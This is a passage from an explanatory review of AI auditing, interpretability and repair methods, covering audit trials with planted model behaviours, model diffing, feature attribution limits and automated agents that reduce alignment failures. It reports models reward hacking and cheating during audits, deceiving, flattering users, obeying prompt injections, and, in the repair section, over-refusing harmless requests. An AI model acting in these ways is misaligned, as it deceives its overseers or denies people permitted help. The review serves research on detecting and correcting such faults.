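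When the model Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, the score averaged 4.8 over 20 audits. With the same target model, the average fell to 1.3 when the researchers gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, and rose to 9.1 when they instead gave it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark.

The score rose in all four combinations of auditor and target when the auditor received the records. But the auditor had also received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the abstract alone produced most of the rise. The rise disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking. They found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions. It is unclear why the codebase lowered the score. It may have tied the auditor to a less revealing scenario or made the task so realistic that the target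 cheated less.

These audits were all black-box, but trials of white-box tools have the same problem. A list of features also adds text to the investigator's context, and a few words on the right subject might help regardless of their source. To show that the activations mattered, a trial would need a comparison group that received an equally short hint from another source, much as Anthropic compared its autoencoder with a search engine.

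### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, using cases from CHIVE, their prompt-editing pipeline. They gave a predictor, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt. The predictor estimated the probability that the edit would change the frequency of a particular behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers had already run every edit, so they knew whether it did.

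In some runs, the predictor could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target's activations. The table shows the predictor's AUC on 1,294 claims about the model Gemma-3-27B.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, even with a second target model or when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of them, and its AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't improve the results.

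The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. A judge model found an explicit causal statement for only three (0.6%) of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions contained vaguer clues for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. The predictor could get nearly all of this information from the conversation.

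One example shows how a description can mislead. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer, because the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

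In another case, the tool did help. Gemma recommended a model that can't generate text as the best one for building a chatbot. The descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that can and can't generate text, and from this the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change its advice.

The test excluded activation patching and steering, which intervene on the model, because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Its results therefore don't show how well those methods work. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a prediction when they can edit the prompt and see what happens. They offer the test as a stand-in for questions that can't be answered by editing the prompt.

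Developers already use interpretability on such questions and describe the results in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) report white-box checks for whether a model recognises a test, reasons about its grader or has negative emotions without saying so. Anthropic hedges most of these examples. It is also reporting on its own products, and Karvonen and colleagues' summary isn't independent either, since three of the four work at Anthropic and the fourth was in its fellowship programme. There are no known answers to check the findings against. Karvonen and colleagues regard a tool's failure on questions with known answers as a bad sign for its use on questions without them.

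### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer who has already audited one version of a model could concentrate on what changed in the next. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that comparing versions is a good way to find "unknown unknowns", tendencies that existing tests do not cover, because nobody has to know in advance which behaviour to look for. The paper extends the comparison to models with different architectures, which matters because new releases often use a new architecture.

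A method from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, needs only the models' output scores. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The method runs the old and new models on the same ordinary web pages and calculates, for each token v,

Δ(v) = new model's logit for v − old model's logit for v

The method lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. If the new model learned from documents about baking cakes, the score for "cake" may rise even on pages about something else.

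On models with planted biases, a single pass of the method found words related to about a third of the biases, without any prompt aimed at a particular one. The method also did better than a rival that compares activations, even when two thirds of the new model's training text was unrelated to the planted subject. In a model that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code, the method found both subjects. It also found a group of word fragments in capital letters, which the model had unintentionally been taught by the headings of the artificial training documents.

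Comparing models can also miss the main change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, compares a method that uses sparse autoencoders with a simpler one that relies on a language model. Both methods revealed that one model had learned to give harmful advice and that two releases of Google's Gemini differed in undocumented ways. But neither detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Instead, they showed that its answers had become shorter and worse, which were real side effects of the training.

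A difference in activations is also hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that it is difficult to tell whether a feature in the new model came from the additional training. One remedy is to start with an autoencoder for the old model and retrain it in stages, introducing the new data and the new model separately at first.

### Why the trials disagree

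White-box tools gave clear help only in trials with planted behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the conflict. Narrow training on one behaviour leaves content in the activations that has no source in the prompt. For example, when other researchers trained models to keep a secret word, one successful way to find it was to read which concepts were active just before the model answered and pick one that the conversation never mentioned. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often in the prompt, like the default channel name in the Twitch example. A tool that reports such a feature adds little to what the investigator can already read, and she still needs to find out whether it caused the behaviour.

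Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for this view in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily four white-box tools revealed the quirk still varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the type of model.

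One of the seven methods worked the quirk into data from the model's original training, to imitate data that contained it naturally. Models trained this way were often harder to interpret than the others. Quirks were generally even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's outputs. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a tool's success on planted behaviour may not reliably predict how well it works elsewhere. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

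The trials also differed in their tasks. The agent in AuditBench started without knowing what was wrong, while the predictor in Karvonen's test was given the behaviour and a possible cause and had to judge whether they were connected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their natural-language autoencoder mainly as a source of hypotheses, and a test that supplies the hypothesis can't measure how well the tool generates them. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such hypotheses are usually easy to guess, but they accept that the tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations or for forming ideas about a planted quirk.

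These two differences can explain why white-box tools helped in one trial and not in the other. They don't explain why black-box tools did better in AuditBench, where the behaviour was planted and the task was to discover it. Both conditions should have favoured white-box tools. The fixed prompts and the weak investigator may explain part of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that white-box tools can complement ordinary prompting on some models. They recommend that researchers test their tools on many kinds of planted behaviour, since nobody knows which kind best resembles a future fault.

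None of these trials measured how well the tools find a natural fault that nobody has noticed, but AuditBench happened to contain one. The researchers had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for unplanned behaviour, and found that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with models that had undergone KTO. They traced it to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples presented a user's message as the correct output. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst case fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and they reran all the experiments.

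They then compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama, using one black-box and one white-box method. They found no trace of the old fault, but did find that the models sometimes invented facts, such as the number of parameters in the fictional system they were playing.

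## Does knowing the cause make a fault easier to repair?

Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models kept writing the user's reply because of faulty training data, and the repair was then obvious. Other diagnoses are harder to act on. A developer may know that her network relies on the chest drain but have no table entry she can change to correct it. Developers also sometimes repair models without finding out why the models failed.

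### What each repair requires

| Repair | What the developer must know | What she must have |
|---|---|---|
| Add or relabel examples | Which kind of case fails, or which labels are wrong | New cases, or someone to check the labels |
| Remove or reweight examples | Which examples teach the fault and which contradict it | The training data |
| Penalise reliance on a feature | What the feature is and where it appears | A way to mask it in the training inputs |
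| Retrain the last layer | Nothing about the mechanism | Data in which the shortcut does not predict the answer |
| Edit the weights | Which output should change, and perhaps where to change it | The weights |
| Suppress an internal feature | Which activations accompany the behaviour | Control over every run of the model |

In the example of the hospital whose portable X-ray machine marks its films, the developer might have 1,000 films, half of them from ill patients, with 950 that fit the marker rule and 50 that contradict it. If she gives each of the 50 films 19 times the weight of the others, the marker becomes equally common among the ill and the healthy, so it no longer predicts the diagnosis. Reweighting makes training less precise, because the effective number of cases falls from 1,000 to 190 by a standard measure, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. Removing films until all four combinations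 of marker and diagnosis were equally common would leave only 100.

She could keep all the films at equal weight and change what training rewards:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · [f(x) − f(x without the marker)]²

Here f is the model's log-odds and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the earlier example, the marker added 4 to the log-odds, so every marked film would add 16λ to the loss. The penalty covers only the feature she masks. If films from the portable machine are also slightly paler, the model can use the paleness instead.

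The last layer of a network combines the values from the layers below into an output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose refitting that layer alone. The idea is that ordinary training often leaves the useful feature intact inside the network, and the last layer merely gives it too little weight. Suppose the lower layers of the X-ray model detect both the marker and the opacity, which matches the diagnosis in 93% of films. Refitting on films in which the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis would change the formula from

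log-odds = 4·marker + 1·opacity − 2.5

to approximately

log-odds = 0·marker + 5.2·opacity − 2.6

For a film with the marker and no opacity, the predicted probability of disease drops from 82% to 7%. The developer needs suitable films, but she doesn't need to know how the network detects either feature. But if the lower layers had never learned to detect the opacity, no new last layer could correct the fault.

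Some methods work even if nobody has noticed the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains a second. A model that follows the marker is wrong on exactly the 50 films that contradict it, so its mistakes are the films that need extra weight. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also aims to correct a model without labels for the shortcut. Giving extra weight to mistakes can backfire, because mislabelled films end up among them and teach the second model the wrong answer. It also works only if the first model still makes the mistakes, and Kumar's Waterbirds results suggest that it may no longer do so by the end of training.

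### Correcting words and concepts

The evidence that explanations help is better when people can edit what they are shown. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues asked 77 people to spend half an hour improving a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. The program started with ten labelled messages and used ten words to sort them. One group could only label more messages, while the other could also see how much each word counted, add or remove words, and drag a bar to change a word's importance. When someone raised a word's bar for a folder, the program acted as if the word had appeared more often in that folder.

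Each action by the second group raised the program's F1 score by 0.34% on average, compared with 0.16% for the first group. After half an hour, the average score was 0.85 for the second group and 0.77 for the first. People who had seen the explanations also did 52% better on a test of how the program worked.

The order reversed when the researchers recalculated the results with every word in the labelled messages as a feature. The group without explanations scored 0.94, and the group with them scored 0.87. The group without explanations had labelled far more messages, 182 per person against 47, and was never ahead after equal numbers of actions. If labels are easy to get, supplying more of them may work better than studying the rule. The study also doesn't show how much of any benefit came from the explanations and how much from the extra controls, since one group had both and the other had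 neither. Its participants were training an undertrained filter further, which is a different task from finding a particular fault.

Few networks have words or other readable features that a person can adjust. Models that base their answers on named concepts are an exception, and Koh and colleagues built some in 2020 under the name concept bottleneck models:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here ĉ is the list of predicted concepts. If the model misses a bone spur in a knee X-ray, a radiologist can correct that entry in ĉ, and the second stage, f, recalculates the grade of arthritis. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made the final answers more accurate. But each correction applies to only one patient, and the first stage, g, will miss the same kind of spur again unless somebody retrains it. If the fault lies in f, or in something the list of concepts leaves out, correcting ĉ may not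 help.

### Finding a fact and changing it

It seems natural to change a fact in an ordinary language model by finding where the model stores it and editing it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of the sentence. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the activations of a few neighbouring layers to their values from the run without noise. The tracing result for those layers is the share of the lost probability that this recovers.

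Next they edited one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. If p is the probability of that answer, the success of an edit is

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

so a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 counts as 0.75. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one matrix of weights. At layer 6, where people normally apply it, the correlation between tracing and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

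ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so location could make little difference. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Results varied much more in these tests, yet tracing still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what another contributes.

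The tracing still shows where information passes during a run, but the best place to intervene can be somewhere else. Earlier tracing had also shown that activations at the last word of the subject matter most, and ROME does work better on average when applied there. The experiments cover only simple facts in two old models, and a shortcut or a habit of flattery might behave differently.

### Suppressing a behaviour while the model runs

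Locating a behaviour was more useful in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026). Wu and Che trained a shared dictionary of sparse features on four open models and used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. They then trained a second dictionary on whatever the first had failed to reconstruct, in the hope that this remainder contains what is peculiar to the new model.

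The researchers planted three behaviours, including recommending a fictional brand of mousse cake, in each of two models. They ranked the new features by how much more active they were in transcripts with the behaviour than in ordinary ones. A feature about the planted subject came first in all six repeated tests. They also tried two existing methods on one of the models, and the best relevant features from those methods ranked 12th and 9th on average.

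To suppress a behaviour, they combined the six top features and changed the activations h at every step of the answer:

h′ = h + α · (ā₁d₁ + … + ā₆d₆)

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, āⱼ is its average strength in transcripts with the behaviour, and α is negative. The planted behaviour appeared in every answer at first. Averaged over the six combinations of model and behaviour, it fell to 58.8% of answers at α = −14, 5.0% at −15 and zero at −16. Making the change only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at −64.

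The planted subject never came up in answers to the ordinary questions used as controls, but it hadn't come up there before the intervention either, so this is weak evidence that the answers stayed good. Wu and Che warn that suppression can make answers generic, and they regard it as a diagnostic test rather than a finished repair. The intervention also leaves the weights unchanged, so the behaviour returns when the model is run without it.

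The same technique partly reduced two behaviours that nobody had planted in the model Qwen-2.5. The model refused every question in one set on political topics, and in another set it always framed social issues in terms of law and order. Suppression reduced the refusals to 64% and the framing to 42%, and had almost no effect on its responses to 100 questions about subjects such as recipes and computer code. These results, measured by an automatic scoring rule, show a real effect, but one far short of the complete removal seen with planted behaviours.

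### Repairs by trial and error

A fault can sometimes be reduced without a diagnosis. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce a named failure in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

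The agents didn't have to establish why a model failed, but they did use its internals. Of their 1,601 proposed methods, 24% involved activation steering. The winning method against sycophancy pushed a copy of the model away from a direction in its activations associated with sycophantic answers, then trained the original to imitate the copy. It closed 26.4% of the gap to a perfect score. The best result was 18.7% when the researchers banned steering but allowed imitation of an unaltered copy, and 4.5% with plain fine-tuning on examples. Steering may account for some of the difference between 26.4% and 18.7%, but the ban also covered several other techniques, and each figure comes from a single series of attempts.

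The winning method against deception closed 82% of the gap, and it used internal evidence in a different way. Earlier research had located factual recall mainly in the feed-forward layers, so the agent changed only the attention layers, which pass information between words.

A steering direction shows which activations go with sycophancy, but not what in training produced it. For these failures, a clear definition and good tests seem to have been enough for progress. The agents did about as well in 30 series of attempts that started from an experienced researcher's idea as in 30 that did not, even though some of the researchers had a detailed theory of the cause. Agents in both groups had access to the same literature.

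In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger, near-current model, and could only write training data to do so. About 2,400 examples brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten failures, and two of the three researchers work at Anthropic.

### Checking a repair

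A restored score can't show that the fault is gone, and a good repair may even lower the score. At the hospital with the portable machine, a developer who removes the model's shortcut loses two points on her own test set, because relying on the markers scores higher there than relying on the lungs. If she adds training films from a second hospital until accuracy at that hospital recovers, the model may have learned to use either the lungs or the second hospital's markers.

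Knowing the cause makes the repair much easier to check, because she can repeat the experiment that established it. Painting out the marker changed the log-odds by 4 before the repair and should change them by almost nothing afterwards. She should also test films in which the portable machine has no link to the diagnosis, in case the model now relies on the paleness of the picture instead. If the failure is intermittent, 100 clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three.

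The tests for edited facts are a useful pattern for testing other repairs. After changing a model's output about the location of Paris, Hase and colleagues would check the original sentence, then a paraphrase such as "Paris is situated in" to see whether the edit had changed more than the reply to one sentence. They would then check that a neighbouring fact about Marseille had not changed.

Chen and colleagues measured how misleading a single test can be. One team of agents tried to fix prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing, and saw scores from only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same failure. On a third, it closed −11.9%, meaning the repaired model did worse than the original.

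A model can also look safer because it has become less useful. When agents worked to raise the score on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6%. Across experiments of this kind, the worst model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Smaller side effects are easy to miss. In the main experiments, the score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every drop was within its margin of error, and the check would have rejected only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only 1 time in 1,024. They weren't fully independent, because some of the ten methods started from the same model, but the pattern suggests a real decline,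 which no single comparison could establish.

In the upper half of the ranking, higher benchmark scores also brought no measurable improvement in behaviour. The researchers ran Petri on four of the models repaired for deception and had their worst behaviour rated from 1 to 10. The untrained model averaged 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Four methods are too few to show where the benefit levels off.

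In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish between failing to find a solution and wrongly believing that one has been found. They argue that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive. One precaution is to withhold a test from whoever designs the repair, as Chen and colleagues did with their unseen benchmarks. Because they then used those benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, they count only the later Petri conversations as a true test of the chosen method.

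## What can a diagnosis not establish?

An auditor can find a neuron that affects a model's output and still misread what it represents. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires one, and the model writes the masculine "el doctor". If one neuron determines this choice, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron may represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "male", its activity isn't evidence of bias, although an earlier layer may still have inferred gender from profession.

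The data contain only two of the four combinations of profession and gender. The neuron is active for male doctors and inactive for women in other jobs. Four rules fit these facts. The neuron could respond to doctors, to men, to anyone who is either, or only to people who are both. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the four. If a third property, such as wearing a white coat, also coincided with the first two, there would be six untested combinations and 2⁶ = 64 possible rules, and the auditor could rule out those involving the coat only if she thought to test for it.

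### Many explanations for one network

A network can have several explanations even when researchers test every possible input. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for a program to test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

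They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, XOR can be read as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when the researchers swapped in values from other inputs. For just two algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches.

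As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but none of the networks had exactly one explanation. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. They think anyone who expects the multiple explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

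A diagnosis that names one group of neurons as the cause of an answer can leave out another group that is also enough to produce it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested small pre-trained language models on two-step riddles. In one, the first step leads to Simba, the hero of The Lion King, and the second to the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they have when the model names the film's main character. The model then answered "Simba". This procedure reversed the model's preference in 28 cases across three models. For each case, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse the preference.

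Yavuz also shows how a sound causal test can lead to a wrong conclusion. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model depended on a constant signal from the 12 neurons. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The zeroing result alone could easily be mistaken for evidence that the neurons carried information about the city.

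Different circuits may be interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in networks that had learned two separate rules.

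Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, objects that two auditors must be able to reach the same conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale analysed one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, with 15,840 combinations of published settings. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and Mahale translated each circuit into a standard statement for such documentation. Two circuits chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. The circuits' functions were almost uncorrelated, which counts against the idea that they were interchangeable.

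Much of the disagreement came from circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carried some information about where the behaviour arises. The study covers one model and one task, so it doesn't refute Bayat Makou and colleagues, who studied other models and a simpler task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests that the level of detail matters too. In five language models, circuits of large components were consistent but much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits of single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent.

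Méloux and colleagues also discuss the more practical reply that an explanation only has to predict and control the model's behaviour. Such an explanation is enough for many audits. If painting out a chest drain changes the diagnosis, the model relied on the drain, however many circuits could carry the information. An auditor needs more to claim that a model can't do something because she has disabled the circuit for it.

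### What attributions leave open

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying a loan, while its average prediction over all applicants is 50%. Income's Shapley value is then the whole difference, +10 points. It would be +10 whether the predicted chance rises or falls with income around this applicant's level, so it can't show the applicant whether a higher income would help.

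*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same problem arises with any number of features. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, both of which Shapley values and integrated gradients have. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term.

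The theorem also has two conditions. The model must come from a class flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do, and some baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. Now suppose that she uses a feature's attribution alone to decide whether small changes in the feature affect the output. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

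Sensitivity is the probability that she detects an effect when there is one, and specificity is the probability that she reports none when there is none. Both refer to the models on which her rule does worst. Tossing a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. The proof shows that any behaviour near the applicant is compatible with any attribution, because the model's output far from the applicant can vary enough to shift the average by any amount needed.

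This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a Shapley value correctly identified the marker on an X-ray, because that model was linear and so had no such bends. The theorem is about worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets to see how often the methods fail in practice. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. However, the image tests were about single pixels, and an auditor usually wants to know about a whole region, such as the marker.

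Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. For example, an auditor may want to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of such effects without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. To test the effect of removing the whole watermark, the auditor needs only one edited copy of each film. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions of correlated features, but shows that attributions to groups of features can avoid it.

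Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same output. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had met this problem in their daily work. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as with the marginal and conditional Shapley values of the same X-ray. But a user who doesn't know what each method measures has no good reason to choose either result. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

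### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns depends on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They paired features across the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its features pointed in nearly the same direction. For the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. For a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of one dictionary's features appeared in none of the others.

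Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, so any single dictionary probably misses features that an auditor could have understood. An auditor who finds no feature for deception might have found one with another seed. The features found also depend on the training text. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a feature for refusing requests, found with text in chat format, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

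Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Removing unstable features barely affected either the reconstruction of the activations or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

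Many unstable features also seem to be different descriptions of the same thing. The unstable features of one dictionary together covered nearly the same region of activation space as those of another. In the same way, two maps can divide a plain by north and east or by north-east and north-west without either being wrong. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% of features remained unstable. Pooling features from several runs also produced more stable dictionaries, with no apparent loss in how well they reconstructed the activations.

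This is reassuring about a model's main features but less so about rare faults. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by the effect on average performance, and averaging also hides rare failures in a held-out score. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. If a trigger occurs in one text in a million, its feature could be unstable and, on average, unimportant.

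The practical usefulness of the dictionaries is also in doubt. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and it lowered the priority of its autoencoder research. That comparison tested detection of a known concept, and autoencoders may still help researchers find concepts they had not thought to probe for.

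### False alarms and clean results

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to emotional scenes. The researchers had tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests, and some matched the pattern they were looking for by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and runs a similar test on a language network with random weights. A probe on the network's activations predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive, although the network had learned nothing.

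This happens partly because random weights don't erase the information in the text, and a probe can learn to use it. The remedy is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and report only what the trained network adds. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with their autoencoders. Features from a random network often received convincing automatic descriptions, but few of these features reappeared with another seed, so the stability check revealed a problem that was not apparent from the descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report such stability checks, or any measure of uncertainty, for the circuits they find.

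Clean results are harder to interpret. Suppose that one model in five has a certain kind of fault, and that a method detects half of these faults and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model has the fault is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If the method detects only a tenth of faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault only from 20% to about 18%. An auditor therefore has to know the detection rate before a clean result can reassure her. Researchers can estimate that rate by planting faults, but the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. The rule of three bounds the failure rate without a detection rate, but only for inputs that resemble the test cases.

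Better tools can't remove this limit completely, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain faults planted by a developer. This doesn't imply that faults from ordinary training are equally hard to find, and an auditor who controls the training process has other ways to prevent tampering.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than testing because it covers every input in a chosen region. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. These bounds hold for infinitely many inputs, and we can compute them without running the neuron on any. A verification program computes such bounds layer by layer. If the bounds on the final output stay on one side of the decision threshold,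 the model gives the same answer for every input in the region.

The bounds usually widen at each layer until they are too loose to prove anything. The program can tighten them by considering separately the cases where a neuron is zero and where it is positive, but 30 undecided neurons may create 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations to check. So most of the proofs concern small changes to individual inputs, in networks far smaller than the leading language models. As of 2026, nobody has proved a broad property such as honesty for one of those models.

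More computing power would not be enough, because a proof also needs a mathematical statement of the property. "No pixel change below 1% alters the diagnosis" is such a statement. The hospital wants a model that diagnoses the disease and not the treatment, but nobody knows how to express that property in terms of pixels.

### Three standards for an explanation

Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability could become a form of evaluation if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a specific test could prove it wrong, and developers need this when they use an explanation to repair a known failure. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and after small changes, which matters when the outputs look right and the explanation is the only evidence of a fault. And it is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under new conditions,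 so that an auditor can anticipate failures. Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models that predict named concepts first | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how a model weights different words | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

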